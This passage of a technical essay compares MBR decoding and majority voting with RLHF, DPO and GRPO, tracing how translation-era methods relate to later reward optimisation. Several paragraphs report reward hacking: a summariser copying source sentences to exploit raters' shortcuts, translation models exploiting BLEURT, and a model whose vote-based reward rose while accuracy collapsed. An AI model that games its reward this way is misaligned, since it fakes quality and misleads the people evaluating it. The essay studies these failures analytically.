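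A combination of metrics can also miss an error if the metrics share a fault. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model translated an English sentence into Korean instead of Chinese. XCOMET scored the translation 97.9 out of 100, and MetricX scored it −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. Averaging the two scores would not have revealed the error, but a language identification program can.

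## Does the approach carry over to tasks other than translation?

MBR decoding needs several outputs for the same input and a way to compare them, and neither requirement is specific to translation. A common method for answering questions with language models uses the same rule under another name.

### Majority voting over answers

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 for questions that a language model answers after writing out its reasoning. The model generates several random responses, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the most frequent answer wins. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that this is MBR decoding with the utility

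u(h, r) = 1 if h and r give the same final answer, and 0 otherwise.

A response's expected utility is then the share of samples that give its answer. Take this problem: pens come in packs of 12, and Priya buys seven packs and gives away 15 pens. How many does she have left? The correct answer is 69. Suppose ten samples give these answers:

| Final answer | Number of samples | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
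| 69 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 59, 67, 71 and 79 | 1 each | 0.1 each |

The answer with the most votes is 69. If the utility required whole responses to match, each would probably score 0.1, because no two would have identically worded reasoning. Self-consistency ignores the reasoning, so it adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach an answer.

Bertsch and colleagues point out that the connection also explains why self-consistency, like MBR decoding, worked better with random samples than with beam search outputs.

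### When agreement is informative

Agreement among candidates is a good sign of quality when correct outputs resemble one another, the utility function can measure that resemblance, and errors differ from one another.

In the pens problem, every correct response ends in 69 and a program can easily compare numbers, so only the second condition is in doubt. Slips in arithmetic produce many different wrong numbers. But the model gets 99 if it adds the 15 pens instead of subtracting them. If the problem's wording led the model to make that mistake in half of its samples, 99 would win the vote.

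Drawing more samples would not help when the model favors the wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability 0.6. The majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 samples and 98% of the time with 101. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 samples and only 2% with 101. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any question with two possible answers, the error from drawing too few samples shrinks exponentially as their number grows, but the error from the model favoring the wrong answer does not shrink.

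Good summaries of an article contain the same main facts but differ in wording. Bertsch and colleagues tested MBR decoding on news summaries, with 30 random samples as pseudo-references and 30 samples drawn at a lower temperature as candidates. The utility was ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two summaries share. The ROUGE-1 score against human summaries rose from 43.16 with beam search to 46.89 with MBR decoding. BERTScore, which they had not used for selection, rose from 87.82 to 88.41. Word overlap probably works here because summaries take many of their words from the article. Both scores are automatic, though. If most of the samples leave out an important fact, the chosen summary probably will too.

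Another option is to compare the facts directly. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert each response into a simpler structure that suits the task and calculate the best answer there:

| Structure | Measure of difference | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| One label | same or different | the most frequent label |
| Set of items | number of items in only one of the two sets | every item that occurs in at least half of the samples |
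| Network of facts | number of facts in only one of the two networks | every fact that occurs in at least half of the samples |
| Point in a space of meanings | angle between the points | the average direction |

The best answer may be one the model never gave. Suppose that three samples name the primary colours of light as red and green, green and blue, and red and blue. Each colour occurs in two of the three samples, so the best set is red, green and blue. That set differs from each sample by one colour, whereas each sample differs from the three samples, itself included, by an average of 1.33 colours. Tomov and colleagues report that such answers consistently beat beam search and self-consistency in question answering, summarisation and translation. However, a set of facts still has to be written up as a summary, and an average direction still has to be turned into a readable sentence.

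Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, studied systems that have to turn facts back into text. They generated 32 reports for each chest X-ray and recorded which of 14 medical findings each report mentioned. Including only the findings that a majority of reports mentioned was often the wrong rule. They compared this rule with a threshold chosen on separate data to maximise macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives rare and common findings equal weight. Averaged over 13 report generators, the chosen threshold raised macro-F1 by 0.064 on one collection of X-rays and 0.055 on another. But on the second collection it lowered micro-F1, which pools all the decisions, by 0.142. The best rule therefore depends on how much a missed rare finding matters compared with a false alarm.

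Even with accurate findings, the finished report was not reliably better. When a model wrote reports from the selected findings, it left out some incorrect ones but also some correct ones. Choosing one of the 32 existing reports avoids this step, but the choice depends on the utility. For all 13 generators on the first collection, selecting with a utility based on word overlap gave reports with less accurate findings than selecting with one based on agreement about findings.

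Stories do not meet the first condition. Two good stories about a lighthouse keeper may share nothing but their subject, and a utility that compares their texts will favour the story most like the others, which may just be the most conventional. Teaching and peer review raise a similar problem, because good teachers choose different ways to help a student and competent reviewers disagree about papers. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, argue that a utility between two outputs is often hard to define in such tasks. Instead, they rate how well a tutor's response suits each of several teaching strategies and average the ratings, weighting each strategy by its probability. For reviews, they use the paper's possible scores in place of teaching strategies.

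This improved the outputs on their measures of utility. They also tried a more cautious rule that chooses the response whose worst result across the plausible strategies is best. It sometimes made the outputs worse by favouring generic responses, which are never very wrong under any strategy.

### A language model as the utility

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the utility for open-ended instructions, such as requests for advice or a piece of writing. Their judge, Prometheus-2-7B, scores a response from 1 to 5, given the instruction, a scoring guide and a reference answer. The other candidates served as the references. Prometheus can also score a response without a reference, so the same judge could be used for best-of-n.

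They drew 30 candidates per instruction from each of five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and evaluated the chosen responses on two benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a response beats one by GPT-4, with a correction for length. MT-Bench rates responses from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from greedy decoding:

| Selection method | AlpacaEval 2.0, percentage points | MT-Bench |
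|---|---|---|
| Longest candidate | −3.51 | −0.04 |
| Best-of-n with Prometheus | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| MBR with a text-embedding model | −1.42 | +0.03 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |

MBR decoding also beat best-of-n with all the other judges Wu and colleagues tried. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, MBR decoding gained 0.41 on MT-Bench and best-of-n gained 0.06. They suggest that language models judge better when they have an answer to compare with, and that averaging many scores evens out individual mistakes. Best-of-n also gives each candidate a single score on a five-point scale, so many of the 30 candidates probably tie for first place.

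The largest gains were in writing tasks, including creative writing, which seems to contradict the argument about stories. But Prometheus is given the instruction and the scoring guide as well as the reference, so it can give a good story a high score even if the reference tells a different one. A candidate's average score may therefore partly reflect repeated judgements of its quality. The candidates were also fairly similar, because Wu and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 0.3. Utilities that measure only resemblance brought less than half the gain on both benchmarks.

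Wu and colleagues then trained models on these choices, as Yang and colleagues had done for translation. They first finetuned two Llama-2 models on 3,000 example conversations. Each model then generated 12 responses to each of 3,000 new prompts, MBR decoding with Prometheus ranked them, and the best and worst formed a preference pair for DPO. They repeated this twice, with new prompts and the latest model each time. All the models in the table use greedy decoding except where it says otherwise:

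| Model | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Before DPO, with MBR decoding | 9.99 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| One round of DPO | 5.68 | 10.8 | 5.78 | 6.48 |
| Two rounds | 7.22 | 13.9 | 6.11 | 6.73 |
| Three rounds | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |
| Three rounds, pairs ranked without references | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |

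After three rounds, greedy decoding did better than the original model with MBR decoding in three of the four comparisons. Repeating the process helped here, as it had with RAFT, which also used new prompts in each round. The rejected responses mattered too. When Wu and colleagues finetuned the 7B model on only the winning responses for three rounds, it scored 6.48 on AlpacaEval and 5.51 on MT-Bench.

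The trained models write longer responses, and MT-Bench does not correct for length, but their scores also rose on AlpacaEval, which does. Wu and colleagues report that a human study supported the automatic results. The gains were smaller for mathematics and programming, which were less common in the training prompts.

### The majority answer as the reward

For questions with a single correct answer, a model can also learn from its own majority vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. It generates 64 responses to each question. Responses that give the most frequent answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 responses.

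The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model also improved on mathematics tests it had not trained on. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, a smaller version of the model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training on these problems cut the average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2%, possibly because the model learned to state its answer and stop.

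Training works even when the majority is often wrong, which is still surprising. For AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the wrong answers being scattered. Suppose that in the pens problem the wrong answer, 99, had four votes and the correct answer, 69, had two. The responses with 59, 67, 71 and 79 would still correctly get a reward of 0.

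This explanation is incomplete, because only responses that answer 99 would receive a positive reward. GRPO would make 99 more probable and the correct answer less probable, no matter how many other wrong answers correctly received 0.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a better explanation. A model updates its parameters on many questions at once, and they found that a question's own responses account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effects of correct majorities add up, while the effects of wrong majorities cancel out if the mistakes differ from question to question. In one batch, the majority was wrong for 76 questions, but they estimated that the update made correct answers more probable for 82% of them.

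They confirmed this by corrupting rewards based on the true answers. The average direction of the update stayed the same when they reversed 30% of these rewards at random, but changed when they reversed the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The second condition is therefore different in training, where errors have to scatter across questions as well as within each one. Even so, training on the true answers eventually did better than training on majority votes.

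*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case of a shared error, in which a small model learned from majority votes to answer "1" to almost every question. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about how often 1 was the correct answer. A model that always gives the same answer earns the full reward because its answers always agree.

Training repeatedly on a few questions is also risky, because each question then has more influence on its own answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained models on up to 64 multiple-choice questions at a time and found that the models settled on one answer to each question early in training. If two answers start out almost equally probable, chance in the first few samples can decide between them. In one simulation, the answer that started in second place won 30%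 of the time. Once an answer reached a probability of 95%, it remained the leading answer in all 1,792 questions they followed further. Training on a small set can still bring gains, as it did with the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, also found such rewards useful for small test sets.

Wang and colleagues applied Zuo and colleagues' method to five other models and measured accuracy at the end of training, without picking the best intermediate version:

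| Model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after | MMLU-Pro mathematics, before | MMLU-Pro mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7 | 62.3 | 0.8 | collapsed | 39.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 | 70.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 | 79.5 | 6.1 | 17.4 | 72.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2 | 77.9 | 8.0 | 15.2 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
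| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 | 57.4 | 0.3 | collapsed | 43.5 | collapsed |

On AIME 2025, training collapsed for the two models that had solved almost nothing beforehand. Low starting accuracy does not explain the failures on MMLU-Pro, where the smallest Qwen model started at 39.5%, since the same model improved from 22.0% to 33.6% on another set of competition problems. Training may have failed on MMLU-Pro because the questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers are spread over only a few options. The researchers did not test this explanation, and two models did improve on MMLU-Pro.

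Wang and colleagues propose smaller updates for questions with a close vote. Their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it collapsed in the same two cases on AIME 2025. A close vote means the majority might change with new samples, but a large majority can still be wrong. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards only answers with a strong majority, so it has the same limitation. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) found that a model trained on its own majority answers about charts became more confident in wrong answers for some chart types.

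Correcting a confident but wrong majority requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check the answers before the model learns from them. A separately trained verifier may not be enough. *TRUER* (2026) points out that a verifier that learns from majority answers can learn their errors too. A check also helps only if it does not repeat the misreading that produced the wrong answer. In the pens problem, a calculator would find that 7 × 12 − 15 is 69, but it would also confirm that 7 × 12 + 15 is 99.

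## How much of later reward optimisation was already there?

Researchers developed DPO for chat assistants and summaries, and GRPO for mathematics. Both grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's comparisons of a model's outputs into a reward and trains the model to increase it. When RLHF reached large language models in 2019, translation researchers had been training systems on scored candidates for sixteen years, and some of their formulas are the same as those in the later methods.

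### Reward minus a penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model generated four continuations of a passage or four summaries of an article, and a person picked the best. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then used PPO to train the language model to score higher on the reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and asked people to compare two summaries at a time.

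In both cases the training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty. If P is the model in training, P₀ the frozen starting model and r(y) the reward of output y, training maximises

Σ P(y) × r(y) − β × KL(P, P₀), where KL(P, P₀) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / P₀(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The best possible distribution has a simple form:

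P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To show that P* is the optimum, we solve its formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(P*(y) / P₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(P, P*). Only the KL divergence depends on P, and it is smallest when P equals P*, so the objective is largest there.

In the example with candidates A, B and C, the QE scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.85 can serve as rewards:

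| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.30 |

Without the penalty, the best model would always output C. That is also the ideal under minimum risk training, which has no such term.

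The nearest precedent in translation for RLHF's KL-penalised objective is Smith and Eisner's annealing, which minimised the risk minus T times the entropy. Because the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over N candidates is log N minus the entropy, this is the RLHF objective with T in place of β and a uniform starting distribution. But they lowered T towards zero during training, whereas RLHF keeps the penalty and uses a fluent language model as the starting distribution.

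Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In their style experiments, where people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues found that as the penalty got weaker, people's ratings of the summaries first improved and then fell, and eventually a higher predicted reward went with a worse summary.

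Training does not necessarily reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this with a reward they could compute exactly, the output of a classifier that recognises positive reviews. After two million continuations, a small model's reward was still clearly below the best possible at the same KL divergence. More training closed most of the gap.

### From the optimum to DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the reward:

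r(y) = β log(P*(y) / P₀(y)) + β log Z

It is of little use by itself, because Z is a sum over all possible outputs. But reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which needs only differences between rewards. It assumes that people prefer y₊ to y₋ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₋) − r(y₊)))

Both outputs answer the same input, so they share the same Z, and it cancels:

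r(y₊) − r(y₋) = β × [log(P*(y₊) / P₀(y₊)) − log(P*(y₋) / P₀(y₋))]

A reward model learns by minimising log(1 + exp(r(y₋) − r(y₊))) over people's choices. Substituting the expression on the right for the difference in reward, and the model in training for P*, gives the DPO loss. The language model then acts as its own reward model, so one stage of training replaces two.

The derivation assumes that the preferences are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. In translation, a metric usually ranks the pairs, and it always ranks a given pair the same way. Suppose the metric scores C at 0.85 and B at 0.60, and β is 0.2. The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of C against B by exp(0.25 / 0.2), or about 3.5. DPO would arrive at the same factor if B won 44% of the comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a difference of 0.25. But if C always wins, the DPO loss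 keeps falling as the odds grow, so no finite factor is best. In practice, the length of training and the other sentences in the training data limit the change. DPO on metric-ranked pairs therefore differs from maximising the metric with a KL penalty, and the size of the score difference has no effect unless the developers use it to choose or weight the pairs.

### Pairwise ranking and DPO

The loss that Hopkins and May used to tune statistical systems is a close relative. In a log-linear model, subtracting one candidate's log-probability from another's removes the constant that they share:

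log P(y₊) − log P(y₋) = w · (f(y₊) − f(y₋))

The right-hand side is the difference between the two scores. Pairwise ranking applies a logistic loss to this difference, which gives log(1 + exp(log P(y₋) − log P(y₊))). This is exactly the DPO loss with β = 1 and no frozen model. The match depends on the logistic loss, and Hopkins and May note that their method also works with other linear classifiers, which would minimise a different loss.

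Leaving out the frozen model changes which pairs matter. If the frozen model is also log-linear, with weights w₀, the DPO margin is

M = β × (w − w₀) · (f(y₊) − f(y₋))

In the French example, "he goes not" is better than "she not go", and the difference between their features is (−4, 3). With weights of −2 and 1, the better candidate leads by 11, so the pairwise ranking loss is about 0.00002 and the pair has almost no influence. If DPO started from these weights, M would be zero and the loss would be 0.69, the same as for a pair in the wrong order. This is because DPO's loss depends on how far the system has moved in the right direction since training began, not on whether it ranks the pair correctly. CPO drops the frozen model, which restores the pairwise ranking loss apart from the factor β, and adds a finetuning term.

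Training a whole network instead of a few thousand weights also matters. With fixed features, the logistic loss has no poor local optima, so an ordinary classifier can find the best weights for a given set of pairs, which is not guaranteed with a neural network. On the other hand, tuning drew new candidates in every round, while basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

### Minimum risk training and GRPO

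*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO to save memory. PPO trains an additional network, usually about as large as the language model, to predict the reward to expect, and subtracts this prediction from the actual reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaces the prediction with the average reward of several outputs for the same question. Each output i in a group of G gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

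and training maximises the average, over the outputs and over the tokens in each output, of

min(ρ × Aᵢ, clip(ρ) × Aᵢ) − β × KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the sample. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, once a token in a good output has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. Clipping matters only when training takes several steps on the same samples. The experiment in *DeepSeekMath* used one step per batch, so ρ was always 1.

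In that case, and leaving the penalty aside, each output pushes the parameters in the direction Aᵢ × ∇ log P(yᵢ), divided by its length. The minimum risk training update, written with rewards u instead of losses, is

α × Σ Q(y) × (u(y) − ū) × ∇ log P(y)

where ū is the average reward weighted by Q. Both rules compare an output with others for the same input. The difference shows in the earlier example with model 1, if each candidate appears once in the sample. The last three columns give the factor in front of ∇ log P(y), without the common factor α in the column for small α and without GRPO's division by length.

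| Candidate | Reward | Probability | MRT, α = 1 | MRT, α near 0 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.45 |
| y₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| y₃ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

When α is close to zero, MRT weights all candidates equally, and its factors are the same as GRPO's except that GRPO divides by the standard deviation (0.29 here). Shen and colleagues got their best results with α at 0.005, so the two methods are closer in practice than they look from their formulas. Another reason to prefer a small α is that sampled sentences are usually all different, and probable ones are already more likely to enter the sample. With α at 1, Q gives them extra weight a second time.

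Several differences remain:

- Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to inputs on which the outputs score nearly alike. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.65. If four are right, each has an advantage of 1. Without the division, the figures would be 0.88 and 0.5.
- Dividing by length spreads the same advantage over more tokens. Each token of a wrong answer with 400 tokens gets a quarter of the push that it would get in a wrong answer with 100.
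- Shen and colleagues removed duplicates and added the human reference to the list. GRPO keeps duplicates and uses only the model's own outputs. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also ran MRT without adding the reference, so that difference is not essential.
- Subtracting a plain average of independent samples shrinks the expected update slightly but does not change its direction, which is still towards a higher expected reward. Choshen and colleagues proved that MRT's weighted average gives no such guarantee. GRPO loses part of this advantage when it divides by the standard deviation and by length.
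- GRPO has a KL penalty, with β at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and MRT has none.

GRPO doesn't always include the penalty, however, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out. The frozen model can also be updated during training. In one version in *DeepSeekMath*, the current model replaces it at the start of each round, and Attia and Fikri updated theirs every 16 steps. With these updates, the penalty slows the model's change but doesn't limit how far it can eventually get from its starting point. Hopkins and May's rule of keeping 90% of the previous weights in each round worked in much the same way.

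### How far best-of-n can move a model

Best-of-n changes no parameters, but we can still measure how far its outputs are from those of the original model. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score and that each one has only a tiny probability. If a share q of the model's outputs score lower than y, then y is the best of n samples n × q^(n−1) times as often as it is a single sample. With n at 8, the very best outputs become eight times as frequent and an output of median quality becomes one sixteenth as frequent. The average logarithm of this factor is the KL divergence,

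log n − (n − 1) / n

which is 1.20 nats for 8 samples, 2.50 for 32, 4.55 for 256 and 5.93 for 1,024.

Many papers, including the one by Stiennon and colleagues, give this formula as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model has two equally probable outputs, one of which has a higher reward. The distribution can't move by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. For A, B and C with eight samples, the true value is 1.02 nats, while the formula gives 1.20. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n samples, as is usually the case when translating long sentences.

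The factor n × q^(n−1) also has the form of the RLHF optimum if the reward is log q and β is 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore gives the same result as ideal KL-penalised training on an output's rank, with a penalty that weakens as n grows.

Training can move a model much further from its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their model 10 nats when they trained it to write cheerful continuations. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach that limit. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with weaker penalties, one model moved 250 nats, which would take best-of-n about 10¹⁰⁹ samples. But when best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the starting model.

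These results assume a fixed reward, but the expected utility in MBR decoding isn't fixed. This makes little difference for a single round of selection. No rule for choosing among n independent samples can output a translation more than n times as often as the model generates it, so the KL divergence of the output distribution from the model's is at most log n, or 5.55 nats for 256 samples.

The difference is fundamental in repeated training, because the expected utilities change with the model unless the pseudo-references stay fixed. In the example with A, B and C, the average expected utility of the model's own outputs is 0.58. It would rise to 1 for any model that always gave the same translation, even a wrong one, and majority voting has the same weakness.

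### What was reused and what was new

| Element | Translation before 2019 | RLHF, DPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | n-best lists, later up to 100 random samples | Reused, with 64 samples per question in *DeepSeekMath* |
| A score for the whole output | BLEU and similar metrics | Reused, with a different source for the score |
| Contrast within a group | MRT | Reused in GRPO |
| Logistic loss on pairs | Pairwise ranking | Reused in reward models and DPO |
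| New candidates as the model changes | The tuning loop, MRT | Reused in PPO and GRPO, but not in basic DPO |
| Reward model learned from comparisons of the system's outputs | Not in tuning or MRT, though some work learned rewards from human ratings | New as the standard source of the reward |
| KL penalty towards the starting model | Only an entropy term | New |
| Tasks without references | Tuning and MRT needed a reference for every sentence | New |
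| Checkable rewards | None | New, mainly in mathematics and programming |

The learned reward model probably matters most, because it changes what training optimises. Stiennon and colleagues compared theirs with ROUGE, the word-overlap metric for summaries. They used each score to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries and had people judge the results. Quality peaked with fewer candidates, and at a much lower level, when ROUGE made the selection. ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on human examples. For summaries from models trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with people 62% of the time. A word-overlap metric can separate poor outputs from decent ones but is much less useful for comparing good ones.

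The new reward also made new tasks possible. A cheerful continuation of a story has no reference, but people can say which of four continuations they like best. Stiennon and colleagues used such comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only from human-written summaries. The project needed almost 65,000 comparisons and thousands of hours of work by the people who made them.

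Human comparisons also have faults. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The researchers suspect that raters looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. The model exploited a weakness in the raters' judgement, much as translation models exploited weaknesses in BLEURT.

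When a program can check the answer, no judge is needed. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0, which GRPO then uses as before. Translation has no equivalent, because no program can decide whether a translation is right. But the correct answer in mathematics serves as a reference, and comparing the final answer with it applies the same 0/1 loss that Kumar and Byrne found too strict for translation, though only to that answer and not to the rest of the output.

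*DeepSeekMath* puts many of these methods into one scheme. Finetuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO all multiply ∇ log P by some coefficient, and they differ in where the outputs come from, what scores them and how the score becomes a coefficient. To test whether the source of the outputs matters, the researchers finetuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on its own correct solutions, sampled from either the original model or the current one. The two versions did about equally well at first, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later on. New candidates also made a large difference in the statistical tuning loop.

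### Translation from human ratings

Resemblance does not show that machine translation influenced later reward optimisation, or the reverse. The clearest link between the two is work that used people's ratings as the reward for translation. The policy gradient needs only a number for each output, so a rating can replace BLEU, and the rater does not have to write a translation.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer trace this idea to Artem Sokolov and colleagues in 2016 and to Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber in 2017. Both groups studied what they call bandit feedback, in which the system shows one translation and receives a score for only that translation. Nguyen and colleagues simulated human ratings by distorting BLEU scores in several ways. Julia Kreutzer, Sokolov and Stefan Riezler applied the approach to neural models in 2017 and found that subtracting the average of past rewards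 improved the results. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues used human ratings of translations. Ziegler and colleagues describe that work as off-policy reward learning, which means that the rated translations did not have to come from the model being trained.

MRT did not fit this setting well. As Kiegeland and Kreutzer point out, it needs several scored outputs for every input, which is a lot to ask of a person. A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements solves this problem because it can score as many samples as training requires.

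### What the founding papers cite

Ziegler and colleagues mention Ranzato and colleagues' training on BLEU, a similar method in Google's 2016 translation system, Nguyen and colleagues' simulated ratings, and Kreutzer and colleagues' human ratings. But they credit the main parts of their own method to other fields. Learning a reward from human comparisons follows Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), who trained agents in simulated environments. The KL penalty follows Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to generate music and dialogue.

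Stiennon and colleagues cite the same four translation papers and another from 2016 on training with BLEU. Their 73 references include nothing on minimum risk training, MBR decoding or the tuning of statistical systems. The only paper they cite by Franz Och, who introduced minimum error rate training, is one on evaluation metrics that he wrote with Chin-Yew Lin. They trace their reward model to learning to rank, a field that developed methods for ordering search results.

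Hopkins and May also took pairwise ranking from learning to rank, citing work from 1999. The shared loss therefore has a common source, and nothing in these papers suggests that RLHF took it from translation. GRPO's group average also has a separate origin, since *DeepSeekMath* presents it as a replacement for PPO's additional network that needs less computation and memory. The paper also argues that comparing outputs for the same question suits reward models because they are trained on such comparisons.

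Translation contributed early examples of policy gradient training on metrics and on human ratings, and the founders of RLHF for language models acknowledged them. For minimum risk training, MBR decoding and pairwise tuning, citations suggest that the two fields reached similar solutions separately or inherited them from the same sources. Citations are imperfect evidence, because researchers may know work that they do not cite.

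More recently, machine translation has in turn borrowed methods from reward optimisation for language models. Attia and Fikri trained a translation model on round trips using GRPO, with the same KL coefficient as *DeepSeekMath*, 0.04.
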